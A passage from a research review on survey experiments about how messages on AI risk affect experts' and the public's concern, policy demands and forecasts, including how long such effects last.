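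Researchers have studied experts even less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings about AI safety. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the data were too weak to establish an effect. No one has shown whether practised forecasters are less influenced by the 1-in-X answer scale than the public is.

### How long effects last

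Most of these studies measured answers within minutes of the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the four groups, either in demand for intervention (*p* = .80) or in support for any specific policy (*p* > .30).

A smaller follow-up can easily miss a remaining effect, but the four groups in this one were very similar. If half of each original effect on demand for intervention had remained, the groups would have been this close only about 4% of the time. The figure would be about 13% if a quarter had remained, and 20% if nothing had. These rough calculations assume that people from all four groups were equally likely to return. Most of the effect had therefore probably gone, though a small part may have remained.

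In those two unusually eventful months, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government fell. About 40% of the returning respondents had read at least one article or blog post about automation or AI. Battiston and colleagues add that merely reminding people of a subject usually has a shorter-lived effect than giving them new information. The statements in their study contained predictions and promises rather than facts that readers could remember and use later.

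It is unknown whether a changed forecast would last longer. A person who learns that AI can now do a task they thought was 20 years away may keep their new, earlier date, because the fact remains true after the worry has passed. To test this, researchers would have to ask people for their date before the message, right after it and some months later, and ask a control group at the same times.
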